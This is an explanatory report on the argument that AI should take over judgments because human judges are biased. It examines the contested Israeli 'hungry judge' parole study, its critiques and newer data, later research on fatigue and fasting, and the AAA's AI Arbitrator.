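# Contested findings about human bias and the case for AI judgment

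## The argument from human bias to automated judgment

Courts, parole boards, employers and universities judge people, and software can now do part of that work, such as scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending, ranking job applicants or drafting a ruling. People who favour handing such judgments to artificial intelligence (AI) give several reasons, including speed and cost. The argument from human bias is that AI should take over a judgment because the people who now make it are biased.

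The economist Jennifer Doleac made a short version of this argument in an April 2017 online article, *Let Computers Be the Judge*. Politico's *Can Washington Be Automated?* (2018) described Doleac as one of a handful of American social scientists closely studying automation in public decisions. Critics were warning that algorithms in criminal justice could be biased. Doleac replied, in a passage quoted by the legal scholar Chatziathanasiou in *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022), that they had missed an important point: "Humans are biased." Doleac wrote that judges decide far less favourably just before lunch, and that their rulings also depend on whether the local football team won that weekend. The claim about lunch comes from a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings, known as the "hungry judge" study, which writers on AI and law cite repeatedly.

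Doleac's reply draws much of its force from being comparative. It does not require showing that algorithms are free of bias, because if the choice is between a flawed algorithm and a more flawed judge, the algorithm's flaws are no reason to reject it. Chatziathanasiou spells out the question readers are meant to ask: could an algorithm really be more biased than judges who keep people locked up because they cannot control their own hunger? Anyone who accepts that picture of judges will find the question nearly settled. But the argument needs evidence about both judges and algorithms, as well as a fair way to compare them. The quoted passage gives evidence about only one.

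### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The people who now make the judgment show the bias.
2. The bias is large enough to matter in real decisions.
3. The AI lacks the bias and has nothing as bad in its place.
4. The people who found the AI better compared it with human judges fairly.
5. The AI's advantage survives in actual use.

Therefore the judgment should pass to AI.

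In the strong form of that conclusion, AI replaces the person who decides, and in the weak form it only advises them. Doleac's title suggests replacement, but the subtitle describes only a case for "incorporating" machine learning into criminal justice, which is compatible with advice. The former British minister and part-time judge Robert Buckland makes the same distinction in *AI, Judges and Judgement*. He separates tools that help a judge decide from a court in which an AI judge rules alone, and places most if not all existing systems in the first group.

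The strong form depends more on premise 3, because no person remains to catch the AI's errors. The weak form depends more on premise 5, because a judge can ignore a good recommendation or follow a bad one.

If one of its premises is false, this argument fails, but other arguments for AI may still hold. A justice ministry could want software because it is cheap, however biased or unbiased its judges are. Chatziathanasiou, who rejects the hungry-judge evidence, accepts that judges can be biased and that decision aids can do good.

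### What each premise requires

Consider an imaginary parole board, which reads a prisoner's file, hears the prisoner and decides whether to grant early release.

Premise 1 is about bias, which in the strict sense means error that leans in one direction across many judgments. The board is biased if it regularly overrates the danger prisoners pose and so refuses many who would have stayed out of trouble. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, by different people or by one person at different times. The board is noisy if two of its panels read the same file and one grants release while the other refuses. The Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) gives bias and noise as separate reasons why an algorithm might outperform people, and a board can have either without the other. If half the panels are too harsh and half too lenient, their errors may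 cancel out and leave the board as a whole unbiased, but a prisoner's release would still depend on which panel heard the case.

Hunger and football results are extraneous factors, meaning that they should have no bearing on a decision. In ordinary speech, people call it bias when an extraneous factor sways a judge, and Doleac uses the word that way. Strictly speaking, if a board turned harsh before lunch, its decisions would be noisy, since it would decide the same file differently at nine o'clock and at noon. They would also be biased if no lenient hours made up for the harsh ones. The distinction affects the remedy, because averaging the votes of several panels that sit at different hours reduces noise but not an error that all the panels share.

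Confounding makes it hard to show that an extraneous factor sways the board. Confounding occurs when two things are linked because a third affects both. Suppose the board refuses more applications on rainy days. If rain falls mostly in winter, and the board also hears its most serious cases in winter, then the season explains the pattern and the rain may have no influence.

Premise 2 concerns effect size, which is how large a difference is, not how sure we are that it exists. Suppose the parole board grants 40 per cent of applications on dry days and 39 per cent on wet ones. With enough records, a statistician could be almost certain that the gap is real, yet it would change the outcome for only one in every hundred prisoners heard in the rain. A fall from 40 per cent to 10 would change it for thirty. Either finding could be reported as "weather sways parole board", but only the larger one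 would give much reason to rebuild the system.

On premise 3, software obviously does not get hungry, but the errors it removes have to be weighed against the errors it adds. Suppose the timing of meals leads a board to wrongly refuse release to two deserving prisoners in every hundred, and a program releases those two. If the program has also learned from old files to underrate prisoners from one district, and wrongly refuses five in every hundred as a result, the board now makes more wrongful refusals than before, even though mealtimes no longer affect its decisions.

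Knowing whether the trade is good requires measuring both the humans and the AI system, which brings in premise 4. The human baseline is the measured or assumed human performance with which an AI system is compared. A fair test of the parole program would give it the same files and the same question as the board. But a tester could easily compare the program's score on tidy, complete files with the board's record on a crowded morning, or with a figure borrowed from another country's judges. Scoring either the program or the board also requires a ground truth, the answer or outcome against which a judgment is marked right or wrong. For parole, this might be whether a released prisoner commits another crime within three years. No such outcome exists for a prisoner the board keeps inside, so the ground truth is incomplete even in this simple example.

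Finally, a program that beats the board on old files may not improve the board's decisions. Members might overrule it in the cases where it was right, or stop reading the files because they trust it. The prisoners who come up next year may also differ from those in the old files. All of these possibilities bear on premise 5, which a test on old files cannot establish.

### The argument in late 2026

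Nearly ten years after Doleac's article, people still make this argument, and the hungry judge is still part of it. *I would rather be judged by a robot*, published on the media-law blog Inforrm on 25 November 2026, is the edited text of a speech that opened a debate at a lawyers' conference. The byline jokingly credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "as told to" Zoe McCallum, who practises media, data and public law. The speech is partly comic, and a closing note warns that the views are not necessarily either author's own. Its evidence about human judges is still worth examining because people who make the argument seriously use the same evidence.

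McCallum begins with the parole study, arguing that human judges grant parole far more often straight after lunch, whereas an AI judge does not get hungry. A footnote describes the finding as contested and lists two published critiques, but the sentence in the speech is unqualified. The last paragraph describes human judges as delivering justice "worse after lunch", which reverses the usual account, in which hungry judges are harshest before the meal.

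McCallum answers the objection that AI is biased with official statistics on the judiciary. Black judges make up 1.6 per cent of the bench, up from 1.4 per cent ten years earlier. Women hold 30 per cent of senior court posts, 69 per cent of court judges are 50 or older, and 70 per cent used to be barristers. To support premise 1, McCallum would also need to connect the make-up of the bench to its decisions, and the speech contains no such argument. Two other complaints are more relevant. McCallum likens the old practice of assessing witnesses by watching their faces to reading tea leaves, and suggests that judges mostly construct their reasons after the event. Finally, McCallum cites the Crown Court's backlog, which reached 80,000 cases at the end of 2025, with some people waiting three to five years for a criminal trial. This delay is a serious failing, but more human judges would also reduce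 it.

The speech's case for AI relies largely on expectation. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that are trained on text and produce text, including verdicts, scores and reasons. McCallum grants that early LLMs were biased because they learned from human data, but argues that better selection of training data gives newer models "the potential to seriously curtail" the problem. That may be true, but the argument then compares what human judges have done with what AI judges may one day do, which is not the comparison premise 4 calls for.

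A day after the post appeared, the education writer Downes (2026), in *I would rather be judged by a robot*, extended the argument beyond the courts to any system of evaluation, including careers and academic work. Downes accepts as obvious the argument's main premise, that humans are far more biased than AI, but resists its conclusion because people sense countless differences between cases that they cannot name. By that measure, Downes writes, AI systems are "still toys".

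Others accept the argument only in part. Buckland lists the familiar influences on judges (hunger, weather, the fortunes of local sports teams, a defendant's mugshot) and finds merit in the case for AI, but adds that AI has its own biases, which may be harder to detect. The legal commentator Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, would have let a "judge-bot" rule on a traffic ticket. Lat reasons that the bot might have been unfair, but that human judges have biases and blind spots too. This is the strong form of the argument, limited to small stakes and consenting parties. Using AI for advice is already common. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* mentions surveys suggesting that most US federal judges use AI tools in some capacity.

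### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has gone further than most courts. Arbitration is a private alternative to a lawsuit in which the parties agree to accept a neutral outsider's ruling. In November 2025 the AAA launched the AI Arbitrator, a system for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the documents-only limit excludes every case that depends on whether a witness is believable. Both parties must opt in; otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration.

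The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure that alternates between software and people. The parties submit their positions, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct any mistakes. The AI then produces a fuller account of the case with a timeline, on which the parties can comment. After that, the parties see nothing more until the final award. The AI summarises the key issues for a human arbitrator, who edits them. It then analyses each issue, with further comments from the arbitrator, and drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed, and signs and issues the final version.

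Formally, then, the software decides nothing, and the American Arbitration Association (AAA) advertises "100% Human Judgment". Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes before the award goes out. This is what this report calls the weak form of the conclusion, but it is a demanding version because the advice arrives as a complete decision with reasons. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators could turn into reviewers of the software's output and gradually lose their independence. The parties would have difficulty noticing this, since they never see the draft and cannot tell how much of it the arbitrator changed.

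The AAA sells its AI Arbitrator mainly on efficiency, with early results of 20 to 25 per cent faster resolution and savings of at least 35 per cent. Publicity around the system also mentions human failings. A feature in The Verge, excerpted in beSpacific's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, introduces Bridget McCormack, then head of the AAA and a former chief justice of Michigan's supreme court, as someone used to correcting other judges' work. According to the feature, the AI Arbitrator would make mistakes as a judge does, but would not have more casework than it had time to handle.

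That pitch is in some tension with how the AAA built the system. Its developers trained it on past AAA construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. Mayer Brown quotes an explanation that the system is "designed to replicate a human judgment". A system that succeeds at this might reduce noise by treating like cases alike where tired or overworked arbitrators would not. But it would inherit any bias that past arbitrators shared as well as their good judgment, and Gorer thinks it could amplify such patterns.

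The AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, where one party is usually much weaker than the other. Legislators and courts have begun to ask how much of the work a human must do. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. A Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* notes that it is unclear how anyone would detect such overreliance unless the AI had left an obvious error, such as an invented citation.

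## What the hungry-judge study found and why it is disputed

The claim that judges are harsher before meals comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), a study of two Israeli parole boards. It covers 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on fifty days over ten months. The boards served four major prisons and handled about 40 per cent of the country's parole requests. On each board, a criminologist and a social worker advised a single judge. The judges had more than twenty years' experience on average. Parole requests accounted for 78 per cent of the rulings. In the rest, prisoners or parolees asked for a change in their conditions, such as a move to another prison or the removal of a tracking device.

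A judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in. The judge chose when to break for two meals, which divided the day into three sessions. The morning snack, a sandwich and fruit, began at around ten o'clock and lasted 38 minutes on average. Lunch began between 12.46 and 2.10 and averaged 57 minutes. The researchers left out cases in which the prosecution and defence had already reached an agreement, because the judges approved every one of those.

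They then classed a ruling as favourable if it granted the request and as a refusal if it did not. The refusals included decisions to look at the case again later, which made up nearly half of them. On this count the judges refused 64 per cent of requests.

About 65 per cent of rulings were favourable at the start of a session. The rate fell to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the meal. All eight judges were more lenient early in a session than late. The gap was also wide among similar prisoners. Among men with a rehabilitation plan and no earlier time in prison, between 52 and 63 per cent succeeded in the first three positions of a session, depending on how long they had served, compared with between 9 and 27 per cent in the last three. Some of these groups had fewer than twenty members.

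The researchers also ran regressions, which estimate the influence of one factor while holding others constant. Prisoners heard early in a session still had an advantage after the researchers controlled for the judge, the gravity of the crime, the months served, earlier imprisonments, the rehabilitation plan and the prisoner's sex and ethnicity. The same regressions showed no significant difference between Jewish and Arab prisoners, which is relevant when the study is cited as evidence of biased judges. The judges also did not seem to work to a daily quota of favourable rulings, since a judge who had granted many requests earlier in the day was more likely to grant the next one.

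Danziger and colleagues suggested that the cause was mental depletion, in which making decisions uses up a limited mental resource. A depleted judge would take the easier option, and refusing is easier because it leaves the prisoner's situation unchanged. In support, they pointed out that favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for refusals) and had longer written explanations (90 words against 47).

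The paper puts less emphasis on hunger than its reputation suggests. Every break combined food with rest, so the researchers could not tell which of the two mattered, and they did not measure the judges' mood or mental resources. When they included both the time elapsed in a session and the number of cases decided in the same regression, only the number of cases predicted refusals. Hunger grows with time, so this result fits fatigue from making decisions better than it fits hunger. But the evidence is weak because the two measures were closely correlated.

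The fall to nearly zero is the most striking part of the result and also the least reliable. Sessions varied greatly in length, so only a few long ones had rulings in the latest positions. The researchers drew their graph from the first 95 per cent of the rulings in each session. In their supporting information, they report that the fall is about 45 percentage points instead of 65 when only the first 80 per cent are included.

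### Why the order of cases matters

Concluding that something about the judge caused the refusals requires assuming that the strength of a case was unrelated to when in the session it was heard. If a clerk always sent in the most promising prisoners first, case strength would be a confounder, because favourable rulings would decline as the cases got weaker, even if the judge never tired.

Danziger and colleagues defended the assumption by describing how the hearings were run. The judges decided when to take a break but did not know which cases would follow it. With rare exceptions, a prisoner's place in the queue depended on when the prisoner's lawyer arrived. The lawyers waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings and left by a different door, so they could not learn that it helps to go first after a meal. In a survey of 23 such lawyers, none named case order as an influence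 on the judge. Of 16 board members, 15 thought order made no difference.

The researchers also compared the first three prisoners in each session with the last three. The two groups had a similar number of previous imprisonments (an average of 1.91 for the early group and 1.95 for the late one), and nearly everyone in both had a rehabilitation plan. The early group had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have counted against them.

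These checks covered what was in the case file, but not whether the prisoner had a lawyer. If a prisoner's place in the queue depended on when the lawyer arrived, it is unclear where a prisoner without a lawyer would have gone.

### Prisoners without lawyers

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard raised this problem in a short reply, *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, which the same journal published later in 2011. They analysed the original data and some of their own, and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a panel judge. Chatziathanasiou, who quotes their main figures, reports that they found the order was not random. The boards tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and start the next prison's after it. Within each session, prisoners without lawyers usually went last. These prisoners made up about a third of all cases and succeeded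 15 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with lawyers.

This ordering alone can make the success rate fall during a session, even if the judge never tires. In a session of twelve prisoners, for example, the first eight might have lawyers and succeed 35 per cent of the time, while the last four have no lawyers and succeed 15 per cent of the time. After the meal, more prisoners with lawyers come in and the rate returns to 35 per cent. Because sessions differ in length, the drop comes at a different position in each one, and averaging over many sessions makes it look gradual. The result looks much like the published graph, with a decline during each session and a recovery after each break.

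The ordering, however, produces a fall of only 20 percentage points, less than a third of the 65 points in the graph and less than half of the 45 points in the trimmed version. It also cannot explain why the success rate was 65 per cent at the start of sessions, when prisoners with lawyers succeeded only 35 per cent of the time overall. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard suspected that lawyers with several clients presented their strongest cases first, which would raise the rate at the start of a session and lower it later, but they did not measure this.

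Danziger and colleagues stood by their conclusion in their published reply. They added legal representation to their data and reran every regression, and case order and the meal break still predicted the rulings. They noted that their critics had no data on case order and so could not have run this test. The researchers knew which prison the prisoners came from on only five of the fifty days, but on those days people from the same prison appeared both before and after a break. Prison staff confirmed that the boards heard lawyers on a first come, first served basis. Lawyers with more than one client on the same day were too rare to matter, at less than one case a day. The critics had also objected to counting postponed decisions as refusals, but the pattern remained when the researchers excluded postponements.

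They did not report how much smaller the effect became once they accounted for legal representation. This omission matters for premise 2 of the argument from human bias, and it is why Chatziathanasiou calls their answer vague. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, thinks the effect is unlikely to have stayed as large. The staff's account of the queue also leaves the original question open, because a rule about the arrival of lawyers does not show when the board heard prisoners without lawyers.

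Two of the original researchers have since studied the same parole setting with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) mainly examined whether early release makes prisoners less likely to reoffend, which first required measuring the effect of case order. Their final sample contains 804 parole rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. The success rate fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent over a session, a decline they describe as "substantially smaller" than the one in the earlier study. They suggest that part of the difference may arise because the earlier study cut off the last 5 per cent of each session and theirs did not.

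The new data partly support Weinshall-Margel and Shapard. Prisoners who came later in a session were less likely to have a lawyer, although eleven other characteristics showed no clear link with position. Before any adjustment, a prisoner's chance of parole fell by 2.1 percentage points with each further place in the queue. When Meier and colleagues adjusted for the lawyer, the judge, the session, the day of the week and the contents of the file, it fell by 1.4 points per place. The adjustment therefore removed about a third of the decline.

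Those two thirds are the best evidence so far that position itself affects the ruling, but they are good evidence only if early and late prisoners did not also differ in ways that nobody recorded. Another of the study's results gives some reason to suspect that they did. Prisoners heard later in a session went back to prison more often, which Meier and colleagues attribute to the extra time they spent inside. Taken literally, their main estimate means that parole cuts a borderline prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, in a sample where 42 per cent returned. The margin of error is wide, but an effect anywhere near that size would be remarkable. If the later prisoners were a worse risk to begin with, they would have been refused parole and reoffended more often even if the judge's state had no effect. The researchers considered hidden differences of this kind and calculated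 that they would have to matter more than three times as much as the recorded ones to explain the results away.

### A judge who never tires

Glöckner suggested that judges might avoid starting a long case just before a break, which could produce a decline even if the order of cases were random. To see how large this decline could be, Glöckner wrote a computer simulation of a judge who is never tired, hungry or mistaken.

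1. The program creates 10,000 cases in random order. Each has a 36 per cent chance of being one that deserves a favourable ruling, which matches the rate in the Israeli data.
2. It gives each case a length. Favourable cases take 7.4 minutes on average and refusals 5.2, as in the real hearings, with random variation around both averages.
3. The judge hears the cases one by one. If the next case would bring the session to an hour or more, the judge takes a break instead, and that case opens the next session.
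4. The program works out the share of favourable rulings at each position in a session.

The program sets the outcome of each case before the judge reaches it, so a case's position has no influence on the ruling. The share of favourable rulings still starts at about 45 per cent and falls steeply, approaching zero at the highest positions.

Suppose six minutes of the hour are left. The judge has time for an average refusal, which takes 5.2 minutes, but an average favourable case takes 7.4 minutes and has to wait until after the break. Case lengths vary, and with the variation Glöckner assumed in the simpler version of the simulation, about 65 per cent of refusals would fit into six minutes, compared with about 25 per cent of favourable cases. Out of every 100 cases that might come next, 64 are refusals, of which about 42 go ahead, and 36 are favourable, of which about 9 go ahead. Favourable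 rulings therefore make up 9 of the 51 cases the judge hears in this slot, or 18 per cent, half their normal share. The remaining 27 favourable cases move to the start of the next session and raise the favourable rate there.

Case length also determines which sessions reach the higher positions. An hour has room for eleven average refusals but only eight average favourable cases, so a tenth or eleventh ruling usually comes from a session that consisted largely of refusals. Danziger and colleagues also report, in their supporting information, that judges were more likely to take a break when a larger share of the day's rulings had been favourable. This would likewise leave the long sessions with a disproportionate share of refusals.

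The simulated judge needs a rough idea of how long the next case will take but does not need to know how it will end. Glöckner suggests that the amount of paperwork, the type of request or the presence of a lawyer could provide this. According to the original researchers, the judges knew nothing about the next case. Glöckner therefore simulated a second judge, who has no foresight and stops only after a case has run past the time limit. The decline vanished for this judge but returned, at about 15 percentage points, after two changes that brought the simulation closer to the original study. The changes were to give each ruling a slight tendency to resemble the one before, which the real rulings also had, and to drop the last 5 per cent of the cases in each session.

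The original researchers dropped those cases to avoid drawing conclusions from very few rulings, but doing so biases the result. The last case of a session is often the one that ran past the limit, and a long case is more likely to do that than a short one. Because favourable cases are longer, dropping the end of each session removes a disproportionate share of favourable rulings and makes the judge look harsher late in a session than he or she was. It also steepened the decline in the simulation of the judge with foresight.

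It is unclear how closely the simulation matches a real courtroom. In the simpler version, hearing times have a standard deviation of two minutes, compared with about five in the Israeli data, so the times for favourable rulings and refusals overlap less than they would in real hearings. However, Glöckner found the same general pattern in a version with more realistic times, in which most hearings are short and a few are very long.

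Glöckner also concedes that time management cannot explain everything. The most obvious gap is at the start of a session, where the simulated rate of favourable rulings is about 45 per cent and the real one was 65. The simulated rate gets no higher because the case that opens a session is the one that would have overrun the session before, and longer cases are more likely to overrun. In every 100 cases, the 36 favourable ones take up about 265 of the 599 minutes, or 44 per cent, so roughly 44 per cent of sessions open with a favourable case. The real rate was also high first thing in the morning, when boards are unlikely to have had many cases carried over from the day before.

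Two smaller mismatches are that the real curve fell more smoothly than the simulated one, and that refusals also increased with elapsed time, which an effect of position does not easily explain. Allowing for the judges' limited knowledge of upcoming cases, Glöckner estimates that time management could account for a fall of 15 to 45 percentage points. The order in which lawyers appeared and fatigue might each explain some of the rest.

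Meier and colleagues tested this explanation on their newer rulings. If judges put off long cases until after the break, hearings at the start of a session should last longer than those at the end, but the researchers found no clear difference. When they left out the last three cases of each session, where the sorting should be strongest, the decline shrank but did not disappear. They conclude that time management is probably not the main cause.

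Glöckner could not run such tests on the original rulings, because the people who had given the researchers access to the data would not let them share it. Meier and colleagues report that Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2017) later analysed those rulings and reproduced the main pattern. Like the original researchers, Daljord and colleagues found no link between a prisoner's recorded characteristics and place in the queue. But the rulings did not fully fit their mathematical version of the theory that depleted judges fall back on the status quo. They could not test other explanations, such as hunger or ordinary tiredness.

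### The argument from effect size

The psychologist Lakens argued in *Impossibly hungry judges* (2017) that the effect is too big to be psychological. Lakens rejected the finding on that basis, without relying on any particular alternative explanation.

The argument uses Cohen's d, a measure of effect size that divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals within a group vary. A d of 0.8 counts as large by convention. Lakens gives the hungry-judge effect a d of 2, the same as the height difference between 21-year-old Dutch men and women. The men are about 13 centimetres taller, a difference that is easy to see in everyday life.

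Because rulings are either favourable or not, the difference between them has to be converted to d, using figures Glöckner supplies. A 65 per cent success rate gives odds of 65 to 35, or 1.86, and a 5 per cent rate gives odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. The first figure is 35 times the second. Dividing the natural logarithm of 35 by 1.81 gives a d of 1.96.

Lakens argues that if hunger affected people's minds this strongly, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45", or people would at least have noticed long ago and arranged their working days around it. Lakens accepts that an implausible result may be true, but holds that an impossible one should be dismissed unless the researchers can show a mechanism strong enough to produce it.

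This is a strong objection to the popular version of the story. Laboratory estimates of mental depletion are close to zero, so hunger or tiredness alone is very unlikely to have taken the success rate from 65 per cent to almost nothing. The survey of board members also supports the objection, because almost all of them thought that the order of cases made no difference, and they sat through these hearings every working day. Danziger and colleagues took this as a sign that the members were unaware of the effect, and suggested that the fall was easier to miss because the rate did not reach zero in most sessions.

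Lakens showed that hunger was not a credible explanation for such a large fall in favourable rulings, but refusals did become more common towards the end of sessions. If hunger cannot have caused a fall of that size, something else must have contributed, such as the order of the lawyers or the timing of the breaks, and fatigue could still have had a modest effect. The objection also depends on which fall one converts into an effect size, because the same formula gives very different results for the other figures in the dispute.

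| Fall in the success rate | From | To | Odds ratio | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danziger and colleagues, as graphed | 65% | 5% | 35 | 1.96 |
| The same rulings, first 80% of each session | 65% | 20% | 7.4 | 1.1 |
| Meier and colleagues, newer rulings | 60% | 30% | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Prisoners with lawyers first, others last | 35% | 15% | 3.1 | 0.6 |

A d of 0.7 would still be a big effect for something as minor as a place in a queue, but it is possible. Putting every prisoner without a lawyer last could by itself produce an effect close to that size.

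The comparison with height also has a weakness. The standard deviation of height describes how much people differ, while for the rulings it describes how much the cases differ as the judge sees them. If most of the prisoners before a board are borderline, a slight increase in the judge's caution can turn many approvals into refusals, though the same increase would cause no chaos in an office or on a road. A large d for parole rulings therefore does not have to mean an equally large change in the judge's state of mind, although nobody has shown that the Israeli cases were that similar.

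### What the criticism leaves standing

Chatziathanasiou concludes from the criticisms that "there is no 'hungry judge' effect", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Ruling out an effect would require comparing early and late cases of equal strength, in large enough numbers to detect any difference that matters, and finding none. None of the critics did this. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard lacked data on case order, Glöckner worked with invented cases, and Lakens argued from the size of the effect. Glöckner concludes more carefully that the original analysis is not conclusive evidence for the influence of extraneous factors, and says that case order and depletion may have played some part.

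These Israeli boards refused more requests late in a session, a pattern that appears in the original rulings and, more weakly, in the newer ones. Whether a prisoner's place in the order caused any of those refusals is uncertain. The newer data offer some support for this, provided that the prisoners who went late were not weaker candidates in ways the files did not record. There is no direct evidence that hunger played a part, because nobody measured how hungry the judges were or observed them resting without eating.

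Anyone who cites the study in support of premise 1 must show at least that a case's position in the order itself sways the judge. A critic of this use does not have to prove that judges are unaffected by hunger or fatigue. A parole board could settle much of the dispute with an experiment that randomized the order of cases and fixed in advance the number heard before each break. Prisoners without lawyers would then be as likely to go first as last, and judges could not put off a long case until after lunch.

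## Later studies of fatigue, fasting, weather, sport and irrelevant numbers

Researchers have also studied how extraneous factors such as tiredness, fasting, lost sleep, heat, football results and dice rolls affect judges and other professionals outside the Israeli parole boards. If several of these effects were real and large, they would be enough to support premise 1 of the argument from human bias without the hungry judge finding.

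### Fatigue

Danziger and colleagues blamed the late refusals of parole on mental depletion from making one decision after another, also called decision fatigue. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested the idea on nurses at 1177, a Swedish telephone service for medical advice. The nurses rate how urgently each caller needs in-person medical attention on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". Calls reach them in an essentially random order, which was not assured for the parole cases, so a tired nurse and a fresh one working at the same moment get the same mix of patients.

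The study is a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved its method and analysis before anyone knew the results. The researchers first explored 203,100 older calls to find fair comparisons. They then settled their rules and applied them to new data on 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would more often choose the rating they usually gave for that type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings, because a high rating is safe and saves the nurse further questions.

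One comparison used calls between 1 pm and 5 pm, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The morning nurses had worked for six and a half hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. The other compared calls shortly before a break with calls shortly after it, for nurses who had taken at least five calls in quick succession both before and after the break. Few calls met these conditions, so the tests were smaller than the figure of 231,000 suggests. The largest overlap test used 9,648 calls and the largest break test used 3,794.

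Neither prediction held up. Andersson and colleagues report Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In all four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the rival hypothesis allowed for effects of almost any size, including shifts of ten points on a scale from 0 to 4. Compared with such a vague prediction, "no effect" does well even when a small effect exists.

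In the overlap test, tired nurses gave slightly higher urgency ratings, by a Cohen's d of 0.05, with a 95 per cent interval from about zero to 0.10. Ratings were slightly lower before a break than after it, the opposite of the prediction. The researchers had planned the test to detect a d of 0.2, half the size of an effect that two of them had earlier reported among surgeons. Their results exclude an effect of 0.2 on the urgency ratings, but not a very small one.

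In the same data, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 per cent of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3 per cent at six in the evening and 21.1 per cent at midnight. A researcher who had only these figures could have mistaken this rise for proof that nurses grow more cautious as they tire. But the people who phone at midnight are probably different from those who phone at eight, when other clinics are about to open. When tired and fresh nurses took calls at the same time of day, they gave the highest rating almost equally often.

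These results may not apply to judges. Nurses do different work, and these nurses used software that guided them through a patient's symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady. The researchers did not ask the nurses how tired they felt, and they had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, so some of the breaks they counted may have been time spent on paperwork.

An earlier study of a similar service points the other way. Allan and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical decisions and time since rest break*, analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 helpline. The odds that a nurse would refer a caller to be seen the same day rose by 5.5 per cent with each call since the nurse's last break. From the end of one break to the start of the next, the odds rose by 49 per cent on average. If nurses referred half of their callers just after a break, they would refer about 60 per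 cent just before the next one.

However, the Scottish nurses' decisions had no significant link to how long they had been on shift. Fatigue that a short rest removes completely is possible, but most people mean something else by being tired at the end of a working day. Researchers in the Swedish break test looked for much the same pattern and did not find it. Their result deserves more weight because they fixed their analysis in advance, although the two services may differ in ways that matter.

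Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, gathered 82 studies, of which 72 were quantitative. They found significant evidence of fatigue in 45 per cent of the cases in which researchers had tested for it. Although this is less than half, it is far more than the 5 per cent or so that chance alone would produce if fatigue had no effect and researchers ran sound tests and reported all of them. Confounding of the kind seen in the Swedish time-of-day figures could explain part of the result, and so could publishing only significant findings. Maier and colleagues also found that researchers defined fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly.

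For judges, Andersson and colleagues cite a 2020 doctoral thesis as evidence for fatigue and two papers as evidence against it. The papers are a 2022 study of pretrial release by Shroff and Vamvourellis and a 2023 study of high-stakes legal decisions by Plonsky and colleagues, which examines decision-makers' motivation as a cause of order effects. An order effect caused by motivation would still be an extraneous influence, and so would support premise 1, but longer breaks would not remove it. It now looks doubtful that fatigue strongly affects decisions of every kind, but weaker effects in particular jobs remain possible.

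### Fasting

Muslims who observe Ramadan do not eat or drink from dawn to sunset for a month, so fasting judges should be hungrier than judges waiting for lunch. In *Ramadan fasting increases leniency in judges from Pakistan and India*, Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023) studied roughly half a million criminal cases and 10,000 judges over half a century, and found that fasting made Muslim judges more likely to acquit. According to *Quality of Justice*, an account of the research from Mehmood's university, the New Economic School, acquittals were 40 per cent more common in Ramadan than in other months, and each extra hour of fasting made a Muslim judge about 10 per cent more likely to acquit.

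The design has several strengths. Because the Islamic calendar is lunar, Ramadan moves through the seasons over the years. The length of the fast depends on the season and the court's latitude, so the researchers could compare long fasts with short ones. Courts assigned cases to judges at random. Non-Muslim judges showed no such increase in acquittals, which makes a cause that affects every courtroom, such as the weather, less likely.

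This result is the opposite of what we would expect if hunger made judges harsh, but it does not refute the hungry-judge theory, because Ramadan affects judges in ways other than hunger. Fasting judges are also thirsty, and many get up before dawn to eat, which changes how they sleep. Most importantly, the month has a religious meaning. In the news report *Judges fasting for Ramadan are more lenient* (2023), one of the researchers suggests that the cause may be the idea of clemency in the ritual, "a little like the spirit of Christmas among Christians". Judges in Pakistan told Mehmood that they were too lenient during the month. Comparing long fasts with short ones does not separate these causes, because a longer fast brings more hunger and is also a more demanding act of devotion.

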